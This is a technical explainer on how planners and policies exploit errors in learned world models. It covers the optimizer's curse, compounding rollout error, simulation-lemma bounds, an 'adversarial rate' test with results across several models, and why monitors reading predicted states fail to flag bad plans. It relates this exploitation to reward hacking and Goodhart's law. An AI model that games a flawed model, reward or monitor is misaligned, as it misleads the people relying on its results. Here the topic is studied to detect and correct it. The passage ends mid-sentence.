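# When planners exploit their own learned world models: lessons from robust control

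## Learned world models, planners and controllers

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Researchers fit one to recordings of a robot, a game or an industrial process, and an agent uses its predictions to compare courses of action before acting. This reduces the number of trials needed on the real system, which matters when trials are slow, costly or dangerous. The method also fails in a characteristic way, because the agent picks the actions that the model rates best, and the model has often rated those actions wrongly. Control engineers met the same problem decades earlier, when controllers that were optimal for a model failed on the real system. From the late 1970s they developed robust control in response, a discipline that treats model error as part of the design problem.

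### What a world model predicts

The simplest world model is a dynamics model, a function

s′ = f(s, a)

that takes the state s of a system and an action a and returns the next state s′. In the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, the state is four numbers (the pole's angle and angular velocity, the cart's position and velocity) and the action is one, the force on the cart. To learn f, researchers record many transitions (s, a, s′) and adjust a neural network until its outputs match the recorded next states. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, minimize the average squared error over the data set D:

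(1/|D|) Σ ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

The network commonly outputs the change in state, which is added to the current state s, so that it need not learn to reproduce its input. Other networks output a probability distribution over next states, usually a Gaussian, and are trained to maximize the likelihood of the recorded next states. Both approaches are supervised learning with a target one step ahead. The loss does not account for the task that the agent will later attempt. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) identify this as a basic flaw of the scheme.

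A robot with a camera has no direct access to s. It receives an image o, and most current systems first pass the image through an encoder Φ, a network that turns it into a vector z = Φ(o), the latent state. A latent world model predicts in that space: z′ = f(z, a). Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, train one by minimizing

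‖f(Φ(o), a) − Φ(o′)‖²

over recorded triples of image, action and next image. They adjust only f and leave the encoder, which others had pretrained on large image collections, as it is. Training both networks on this loss alone would invite a useless solution, an encoder that maps every image to the same vector and so makes prediction trivially perfect.

A video world model predicts the next images directly from recent images and an action. Training compares the predicted frame with the recorded one or, in diffusion models, teaches the network to recover the recorded frame from a noisy copy. A person can watch the predicted video and notice that a cup has vanished, whereas inspecting a latent vector this way requires another network to decode it. However, the video model uses capacity to predict shadows and textures whether or not the task depends on them.

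These models each predict a single step. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action: ŝ₁ = f(s₀, a₀), then ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₁), and so on. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. The model was trained on real recorded states, but from the second step of a rollout onward the state it receives is its own previous prediction, including any errors.

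### Two ways to use one

An agent can use its model to search for actions at the moment of decision. The component that does this, the planner, proposes action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, scores the predicted results and executes the best sequence. For a robot that has to reproduce the scene in a goal image, the score is typically the distance between the predicted final latent state and the encoded goal. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), for example, the encoder represents an image as 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, and the basic score is the mean squared difference over all 327,680 numbers. The designer can change the goal without retraining anything, but the agent has to run a new search for every decision.

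The other way is to train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action, on rollouts that the model generates. The computation is done in advance, so choosing an action takes little of it. The idea dates back at least to 1990, when Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described the Dyna architecture and used the term "world model". A Dyna agent alternates real steps with hypothetical ones and learns from both in the same way. In a maze of 54 squares, with 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip to the goal. Sutton noted that learned models are sometimes incorrect, though this did little harm in the maze.

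An optimizer can use a learned world model to adjust either a list of actions or the parameters of a policy. In both cases, it receives only predicted outcomes.

### How the planner searches

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is one of the most widely used planners. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) give the settings for the version of CEM that comes with two released latent world models, DINO-WM and LeWM. Each plan is 25 actions long. The models predict one latent state for every block of five actions, so a rollout takes five predictions.

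1. The planner draws 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution over sequences. At the start this distribution is broad; a common choice is mean zero and variance one for every entry.
2. The world model rolls out each candidate from the current latent state, and the planner computes the cost of the predicted end state.
3. The planner ranks the candidates by cost, keeps the 30 cheapest and discards the other 270.
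4. It refits the Gaussian to those 30, setting the mean and variance to theirs, and goes back to the first step.

After 30 rounds the distribution has narrowed to a small region, and the planner returns its mean as the plan. Producing one plan takes 9,000 candidates and 45,000 predictions. Settings vary a good deal. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the best 10 of 300 candidates, stops after 15 rounds and takes the first action of the best sequence instead of the mean. In every version, the only input from the real system is the observation from which the rollouts start, and the planner compares candidates using only the model's predictions.

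Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences and scores them with the model, but it moves the plan to a weighted average of all of them. A sequence with cost c gets a weight proportional to exp(−c/λ). A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the few lowest-cost sequences, much as CEM does, and a large λ spreads the weight more evenly.

Gradient planning starts from a random action sequence. It differentiates through the network to find how the predicted cost changes with each action, shifts all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. It needs far fewer rollouts than sampling. After fine-tuning the world model for gradient planning, Agrawal and colleagues matched or beat the sampling method CEM in a tenth of the computing time.

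An agent that executes all 25 actions without observing the results runs in open loop, so a model error at the second action is still uncorrected at the last. Model-predictive control (MPC) avoids this by replanning. The agent plans over a horizon of H steps, executes the first K, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there. K is often 1, so the agent discards most of every plan. It still needs to plan the later actions, because without them the planner could not distinguish a first step toward the goal from a first step into a dead end. Replanning corrects the starting point of each search but not the model, so if the model consistently misjudges an action in the same way, the planner can choose that action every time.

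### The control engineer's words

In control engineering, the plant is the real system, such as a drone or a distillation column, which machine-learning researchers call the environment. The nominal model is the single model the engineer uses to design the controller, and a learned world model serves the same purpose. Model mismatch is any difference between what the model predicts and what the plant does. A controller is anything that turns measurements into actions, including a trained policy or a planner under MPC. Certainty equivalence means designing or planning as if the nominal model were exactly right, as in plain CEM on a single world model.

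The closed loop is the plant and controller together, with measurements fed back into the choice of action. It can behave in ways that neither part does alone. A plant that is stable on its own and a controller that is stable on the nominal model can oscillate more and more widely when connected, for example because the plant responds slightly later than the model predicts. Feedback can also make a poor model good enough for control.

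System identification, which builds a dynamic model from measured inputs and outputs, is the engineer's counterpart to training a world model. Lambert and colleagues point out that the two rest on different assumptions. In classical system identification, the engineer chooses input signals that exercise the plant over its whole range, has practically unlimited data, and expects a model good enough for any later task. In model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward with the help of a learned model, the aim is to use little data. Most of that data lies along the paths that earlier versions of the agent took toward the goal, so large parts of the space have none. The classical account is idealized, and control engineers have long worked with less, but the contrast explains why a world model with a very low average error can be useless a short distance from its data.

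### From "model bias" to "model exploitation"

Schneider's 1996 paper, *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, gives an early and very clear example. The task was to move a cart quickly over a long distance without dropping the pole balanced on it. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a slow, safe controller, then used dynamic programming to compute the best action under that model for every cell in a grid of states. The resulting policy succeeded from a distance of 12 units but crashed from farther out. Schneider concluded that the best path according to the model ran through pole angles and angular velocities far from any in the data.

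His remedy came from dual control, a branch of control theory in which a controller accounts for its uncertainty and, when useful, acts to reduce it. He used a form of regression that returns a distribution instead of a point, very wide where data are scarce, and averaged the cost over that distribution. An action with an uncertain result then had a high expected cost, because it carried some probability of a failure, which was assigned a cost of a million. With the same 50 data points, the cautious policy covered 17 units at a cost of 12,393, keeping the pole within 0.13 radians (about seven degrees) of upright. Two more rounds of collecting data and replanning reduced the cost to 6,270, and the pole never fell. This is one simulated problem with four state variables, but because the data were the same, the difference between the crash and the success can be attributed to whether the planner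 accounted for the model's uncertainty.

By 2011 the problem was called "model bias". Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use the term in *PILCO* for the built-in assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough, and they credit Schneider, among others, with pointing it out. They write that a model's predictions away from the training data are "essentially arbitrary, but they are claimed with full confidence".

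Around 2018, as neural networks replaced the smaller models, descriptions of the problem shifted their emphasis from the model to the optimizer. Kurutach and colleagues cited "model bias" as the older name but described a policy that "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available". *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) also kept the old term while describing policies that overfit to a model's deficiencies. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, has a section on "cheating" the model, which a game-playing agent learned to do when trained inside one. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues put "model exploitation" in quotation marks and called it a challenge that several recent works had raised. The robotics review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) listed it as well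 known.

"Model exploitation" is the newer and more exact term. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) informally defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their order is reversed under the true dynamics. This definition does not depend on the size of the error. A model that overstates the cost of every plan by the same amount can be badly biased but still safe to plan with, because it ranks the plans correctly. However, even a model that is accurate nearly everywhere is exploitable if the search can reach a single error that makes a poor plan look better than a good one. Model exploitation therefore occurs when an optimizer prefers a plan or policy because the model wrongly rates it above a better one. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed. In one of their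 examples, the model predicts success, but the simulated agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall.

Exploitation is not inevitable in practice. Janner and colleagues looked for it in a simulated hopping robot trained on short rollouts and found that returns under the model closely tracked real returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which describes a gradient planner, reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a swinging two-link arm and tentatively attributes this to a short horizon and constant replanning. In both cases, the designers had limited how far the optimizer could rely on the model.

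Control engineers have decades of experience imposing such limits. They set margins for how wrong the model may be, run experiments to make it accurate where the controller needs it, design controllers that work for a whole set of possible plants, and use feedback to correct the remaining errors. They developed most of these methods for plants with a few state variables, where they could state the mismatch between model and plant in physical units such as newtons or milliseconds of delay. A latent state of 327,680 numbers has no such units, and nobody knows in advance which of its errors matter. Anyone who builds an agent on such a model, or has to judge whether it is safe to run, needs to know which of these methods still work and what must replace the others.

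## Why optimization finds the model's errors

A planner that executes the action sequence with the best prediction runs into the model's errors much more often than one that picks sequences at random, which would encounter them about as often as they occur. This happens even when the model is right on average. Part of the explanation is statistical and applies to any choice based on estimates, whether the options are plans, oil fields or research projects. Learned world models add to the problem because the search moves away from the training data and errors grow along a rollout.

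### The optimizer's curse

Write the value that the model predicts for plan i as

v̂ᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ

where vᵢ is the value the plan would have on the plant and eᵢ is the model's error. (For a planner that minimizes a cost, value is the cost with its sign reversed.) Suppose the error averages zero for every plan, so that a plan picked at random is worth, on average, what the model predicts. The planner picks the plan with the largest v̂ᵢ, and a plan can get there by being good or by having a large positive error. Over many decisions, the chosen plans therefore turn out worse than predicted. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

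The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Let j be the plan with the highest predicted value and k the plan that is truly best. Then

v̂ⱼ − vⱼ ≥ v̂ⱼ − vₖ ≥ v̂ₖ − vₖ

The first inequality holds because vₖ is at least as large as vⱼ, and the second holds because v̂ⱼ is at least as large as v̂ₖ. The right-hand side is the error on one fixed plan, and this error averages zero. So the left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen plan, averages zero or more. This is true even if the errors are not normal or independent.

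The size of the overestimate depends on details such as the number of plans and the spread of the model's errors. If all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the plan with the best prediction is the one with the most favorable error. On average, it looks better than it is by about 1.5σ among 10 plans, 2.5σ among 100, and 3.2σ among 1,000. The overestimate grows slowly, roughly as σ√(2 log n) for n plans, so a huge search is not much worse than a moderate one, but cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 only halves the overestimate. Halving σ has the same effect without removing any candidates.

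Errors that the plans share do much less harm. Smith and Winkler considered two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the chooser picks an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50% and the chosen option's average overestimate is zero.

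A good deal of a world model's error is shared by all the candidate plans in a given state. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, froze the final candidates of a CEM search, executed 128 of them per state in a simulator, and had differently trained models score the same candidates. In the released models, between 35% and 83% of the variance in the cost error came from a constant for each state, which raised or lowered the predicted costs of all candidates together. Further training cut the prediction error by 23% for DINO-WM on pushing a T-shaped block and for LeWM on moving a cube. This closed half of the gap to choosing with the true outcomes on the block task, but changed nothing on the cube task, because there the training had removed errors that did not affect which candidate looked best. The σ that matters to a planner is the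 spread of errors between the candidates it compares, which the usual validation loss does not isolate.

### When the plans really differ

Equally good plans are the worst case for the overestimate, though also the case in which a wrong choice costs nothing. Smith and Winkler also worked out three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and errors of standard deviation one. By the figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% at Δ = 0 to 73% at Δ = 1 and 92% at Δ = 2, while the overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 and 0.21. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, the result of an error in the simulation.)

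For a planner with many candidates, it is convenient to treat the true values as normal too, with standard deviation τ, and independent of the errors. When a plan's prediction lies above the average, the expected share of that lead which is error is

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the true values vary twice as much as the errors (τ = 2σ), error makes up a fifth of the winner's predicted lead over the average plan. That share rises to half if they vary equally, and to four fifths if the true values vary half as much as the errors. With 100 plans and σ = τ = 1, the winner's predicted value is about 3.5 above the average plan's, while its true value is about 1.8 above. This is about 70% of the 2.5 lead that a perfect model would have found.

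The share of error grows as the search proceeds. In its early rounds, CEM compares candidates of very different quality, so τ is large and even a mediocre model sorts them well. The candidates that survive are more alike, so their true values differ less. Their errors may still differ as much as before, so the ranking comes to depend on the errors. Tian and colleagues found that 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true cost at iteration 10 of a CEM search, but only 44% did at iteration 20. In the formula's terms, the share of error rose from 15% to 56%.

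With independent normal errors, searching harder brings diminishing returns but never lowers the expected true value. Researchers have studied how other errors affect optimization mostly for reward functions, under the name of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. If very large errors are common enough, the top-scoring option is nearly always one with a very large error, and further optimization can be harmful, not just useless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true value and also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which over-optimization occurs.

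Even light-tailed errors can mislead a planner if their typical size varies from plan to plan. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Predictions are exact for plans with true values above 1 or below −1, while the mediocre plans in between have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans tends to zero, which is no better than picking at random. Very high scores come more often from mediocre plans with large errors than from excellent plans with accurate predictions. In a world model, the noisy predictions tend to be for plans unlike anything in the training data.

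### The search leaves the training data

Training keeps the model's average error low on the recorded transitions, but the planner draws its candidates from a different distribution. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the one-step error on the planner's first candidates by the training error plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the planner's initial distribution and the distribution of actions in the data. The designer can shrink that penalty by starting the search from actions like the recorded ones. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution, because the model's predictions, including their errors, then determine where the next candidates come from.

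For gradient planning, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split the update into its parts. Write the predicted cost of a plan a as C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a), where ε is the model's optimism. The direction in which the planner moves the actions is then

−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε

Every optimization step partly improves the real outcome and partly increases the model's overestimate of it. As the plan nears a real optimum, the first effect shrinks, but the second need not. A small error can also change steeply with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues point out that training on next-state prediction does not encourage smooth gradients with respect to the actions.

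Liu and colleagues tracked this in a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze. Starting from 720 saved states, they executed the plan at several stages of the search. The first 10 gradient steps lowered the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, the true error was 23.4, but the predicted error had kept falling and the gap between the two had widened from 8.6 to 16.7.

In a second experiment, the same frozen model ranked sets of eight plans. When the plans were action sequences recorded from similar starting points, its predictions were too optimistic by 1.9 on average, and it picked the best plan 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. When the plans were the results of eight gradient searches, its predictions were too optimistic by 17.4, and it picked the best plan 12% of the time. So it makes little sense to ask how accurate a world model is without specifying which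 plans it has to evaluate.

### Errors compound over a rollout

Suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε, and that the model stretches the distance between any two states by at most a factor L per step. After one step the prediction is off by at most ε. At the next step the model multiplies that error by up to L and adds a new error of up to ε, and so on. After H steps the error is at most

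ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rougher form of the same growth rate. Over 25 steps with L = 1.2, the final error can reach 472 times the one-step error. With L = 1 the factor is 25, and with L = 0.8 it stays below 5 for a rollout of any length. Small errors shrink in this way in a heavily damped plant, while an unbalanced pole amplifies them. These factors are upper limits, since real errors partly cancel.

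*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows that low one-step error does not guarantee that a model is useful for planning either. In its example, a simple shooting game, white bullseyes move back and forth across three targets. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which does not show which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. The model of this kind with the lowest one-step error misplaces a bullseye in the second frame. The game never produces such an image, so there were none in the training data. The third frame therefore contains more errors, and within a few steps the targets dissolve. Talvitie calls this model essentially useless for planning. Another model makes exactly the same errors on real frames, so a loss computed on those frames cannot distinguish the two, but it makes sensible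 predictions from faulty frames and supports planning well.

The planner adds up rewards along the rollout, so these errors accumulate a second time. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound in which the contribution of state-prediction error to the total return can grow with the square of the horizon, while that of reward-model error grows only linearly. According to the survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies for compounding errors help, but none eliminates the problem.

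### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has had a general bound on the damage since Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in their work on exploration. It requires two quantities. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, and h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon: 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99. The model error δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions (the total variation distance). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them exactly, then for every policy the predicted value V̂ and the true value V satisfy

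|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)² = δh(h − 1)

Here too the error grows with about the square of the horizon. At δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.9 for a horizon of 10, out of a maximum value of 10, and 99 for a horizon of 100, out of a maximum of 100. The second figure is nearly worthless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh δ of its probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the predicted and the true distribution over states instead. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains. This leads to the bound

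|V − V̂| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

which gives 0.83 and 50 for the same two cases. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, since Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that attains it exactly.

The lemma holds for every policy, including the one an optimizer chooses. That policy's true value is at most twice the bound below the best possible, because the model may underestimate the best policy's value by up to the bound and overestimate the chosen policy's value by as much. Because the lemma covers every policy, δ must hold for the worst state and action, not just on average over a dataset.

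### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also states its definition of exploitation formally. Let J(π) be the value of policy π under the true dynamics and Ĵ(π) its value under the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The main theorem concerns policies that assign a probability to each action in each state. It applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and all policies with only slightly different probabilities. On any such set, the model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking under the model and the true dynamics, or all have equal value under one of the two.

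Gradients give an intuition for why reversed pairs arise. Wherever the gradients of J and Ĵ point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. There are no reversed pairs only if the gradients point in the same direction everywhere, in which case J and Ĵ have the same contour lines and rank all policies alike.

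With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the model's value function and the true one have the same contours on one small patch of policies, they therefore have the same contours everywhere. So a model cannot rank the good policies perfectly and make errors only among the bad ones. The theorem holds even for the set of all policies within a given distance of the optimum, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

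The definition follows an earlier one of reward hacking, in which an agent optimizes a faulty reward function instead of a faulty model. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. Every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy π′ scores higher than π in the model but lower under the true dynamics. For each policy, count the visits to each state-action pair under the true dynamics, discounting later visits. Define a new reward as the counts for π′ minus the counts for π. Under the true dynamics, π′ scores higher than π on this new reward but lower on the true one, so the two rewards are hackable.

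A wrong reward function can sometimes reverse the ranking of two policies when no wrong dynamics model can. Suppose one reward function rewards action 1 and another rewards action 2, whatever the state. Switching between them reverses the ranking of "always action 1" and "always action 2", but no error in the dynamics can, because the reward doesn't depend on where the agent ends up. Whenever a wrong model can reverse the ranking of two policies, though, some wrong reward function can too.

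### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the same work relaxes the definition. A model is ε-exploitable if both gaps in a reversed pair exceed a tolerance ε. For that to happen, the model must misjudge the two policies by more than 2ε in total, and hence at least one of them by more than ε. If the tight simulation lemma rules out an error that large, it rules out the reversal. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon for rewards between 0 and 1:

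H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H.

If the tolerance ε is 1, the largest reward available in a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. Cutting the model error δ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, then roughly triples the allowable effective horizon, from 11 steps to about 33.

In the limiting case, an agent earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state that gives no reward and that it cannot leave. One action is safe, and the other carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, but the model swaps the two. With a horizon of 11 steps, it predicts a value of 11 for the risky action and 10 for the safe one. The true values are 10 for the risky action and 11 for the safe one, so each prediction is off by exactly 1.

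The square root arises because the tolerance stays fixed while the horizon grows. In the first case above, ε = 1 is 9% of the maximum value, and in the second it is only 3%. If a designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the maximum value, the same bound gives a horizon of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001, so the horizon grows nearly in proportion to the accuracy.

### What the theorem leaves open

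The theorem proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but a planner may never encounter it, and the difference in value may be tiny. The extension to near-optimal policies is little cause for alarm, because when two policies are both within ε of the true optimum, choosing the worse one loses at most ε in value. The serious harm comes when the policy the model ranks highest is a bad one. Whether that happens depends on how the search interacts with the model's errors, through the optimizer's curse and the drift away from the data.

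The theorem also doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed, finite list of plans. Such a planner won't necessarily exploit its model's errors, though there is no general guarantee that it won't. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes a task with two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and the third earns it in only one of the states. Any model of the dynamics, however wrong, ranks these policies correctly.

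The restriction to finite state and action spaces matters more for latent-state models. Total variation distance measures how much probability the model puts on wrong outcomes, regardless of how far off they are. If the dynamics are deterministic and the model predicts a single vector that is wrong in the last decimal place, δ equals 1, and the safe horizon at ε = 1 shrinks to two steps. The formula therefore gives an excellent latent model the same horizon as a useless one. The qualitative lesson still applies to latent models, in that the tolerable horizon shrinks as the error grows. Calculating that horizon requires a measure that accounts for distance, as the stretching factor L does.

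Actual losses are often far below such worst cases. In linear control with quadratic costs, for instance, small model errors degrade performance only slightly. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) compared planning in an ensemble of learned models with planning on the true dynamics, at the same search budget. Planning in the learned models did as well on a pendulum (a return of −177, against −184 on the true dynamics) and on the cart-pole (159 against 151). Using gradients doesn't always increase exploitation either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found every planner optimistic by a similar amount, about 2.1 over 10 steps and 2.5 over 30, and no sign that combining a gradient-based optimizer with MPPI exploited the model more than sampling did. These settings are fairly forgiving,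 but the results show that a reversal somewhere in policy space can be harmless in practice.

Shortening the horizon can also make planning fail. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner with a five-step horizon on 16 robot manipulation tasks, replacing the learned model with the simulator itself so that every prediction was exact. Success fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away. A robot often has to move its gripper away from the goal position before it can grasp anything, and scoring a five-step rollout by distance to the goal penalizes that detour. With a learned model and distant goals, five-step rollouts with replanning succeeded in 30% of episodes. Rollouts that extended as far as the goal succeeded in 47%, although errors had many more steps in which to compound.

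## Testing whether a planner exploits its model

Almost every learned model contains errors that a planner could exploit, but only an experiment can show whether a given planner does. The more informative tests execute individual plans on the real system, or more often in a simulator, and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions. The figures that developers usually publish are not enough to detect exploitation. Validation loss measures accuracy on recorded actions, not on the actions the planner's search finds. A success rate does not show whether failures came from the prediction, the cost function or the search. Most benchmarks also let the agent replan several times per attempt, which can hide a bad plan.

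### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues propose a test that requires no training and no change to the planner:

1. Choose a set of problems, each with a start state and a goal. About 50 are enough for a first look.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual budget, and save the plan it would return after every iteration. For CEM, this is the mean of the sampling distribution.
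3. Execute each saved plan in full from the start state, without replanning. Record whether it reaches the goal, and compute its true cost by applying the planner's own cost function to the final real observation instead of the predicted one.
4. Plot the success rate, the median predicted cost and the median true cost against the number of iterations.
5. Count the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved, and how many of these the final plan fails. The second number divided by the first is the adversarial rate.

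The predicted and true costs fall together and level off if the planner is sound. If it exploits the model, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost stops falling or rises.

The adversarial rate counts a problem only if the search found a working plan and then replaced it with one that fails. The failure therefore can't be due to an impossible goal or too few candidates. On all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the two plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

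The rate does not count problems that no iteration solves. A 30-iteration search also has 30 chances to solve each problem, so a plan that stays near the edge of the goal region can count as solved and then lost by luck. A rate of a few percent is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

### What the test found

In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Tian and colleagues ran CEM on 148 such problems with the released DINO-WM model. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, while the median true cost began to rise after iteration 11. For 122 of the problems, at least one iteration found a plan that worked, but the plan after 30 iterations solved only 58 of them, an adversarial rate of 52%.

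The success curve alone may not show such losses. When LeWM planned to move a cube with a robot arm, the final plans failed on 16% of the problems that earlier plans had solved, but success fell only from 68% to 64% because later iterations also solved new problems.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third released model, JEPA-WM. The table gives the number of problems that the final plan lost, out of those solved at some iteration, with the adversarial rate in brackets:

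| Task | World model | Lost with CEM | Lost with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| PushT (T-shaped block) | LeWM | 15 of 178 (8%) | not tested |
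| PushT | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 (6%) | not tested |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 (0%) | not tested |
| PointMaze (ball in a maze) | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 (0%) | not tested |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Neither the model nor the planner determines the result on its own. CEM with DINO-WM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

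Validation loss could not replace the test. Tian and colleagues cut the TwoRoom model's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by recomputing the statistics it uses to normalize its internal activations, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Why the prediction does not give a bad plan away

Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could identify adversarial plans before they were executed. On the problems that CEM had solved at some point, they measured how well each score separated the later plans that failed from those that still worked. They report the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

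The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. Scores computed from the actions did slightly better on Wall, where some plans used larger actions than any in the training data. The score based on the share of such actions reached 0.63. On Cube, where only 3% of actions left the training range, neither action score exceeded 0.56.

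These scores fail because they are computed from the same trajectory that the planner optimized. The model predicts that good and adversarial plans will both end in a state that resembles the goal, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, the predicted end states of all but one adversarial plan were as close to the training data as real frames are, and on Cube, 95% were. A monitor that sees only the predicted states therefore has little information to tell the two kinds of plan apart.

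### The fault behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in the agent's position. The adversarial plans exploited this with actions that were too large.

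Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator raised the success of CEM's final plan from 39% to 82% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Positions read from the images worked about as well (85% and 3%). To check whether the extra training itself caused the improvement, Tian and colleagues repeated it with the faulty labels. On a set of 50 problems, that model reached 42% success, compared with 84% with corrected labels.

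This is unusually direct evidence of exploitation, because removing one identified error removed nearly all the losses. It also means the Wall figures for DINO-WM are a poor guide to how latent world models behave on clean data. So far, no similar error has been identified to explain the 47% on Reacher or the 16% on Cube.

The model's validation loss was normal despite the fault because held-out recordings from the same source contain the same wrong positions, and a model that reproduces them scores well. The search exposed the fault by finding plans that depended on it. A high adversarial rate is therefore a reason to check what the lost plans have in common before changing the planner. Tian and colleagues' remedy, which compares each planned action with the transition the model predicts for it, raised success on Wall to 76% without corrected labels.

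### The model-simulator gap

Agrawal and colleagues measure exploitation on a continuous scale. Let ẑ be the final latent state that the model predicts for a plan, o the image that the simulator produces after executing it, and z_goal the encoded goal. The model-simulator gap is

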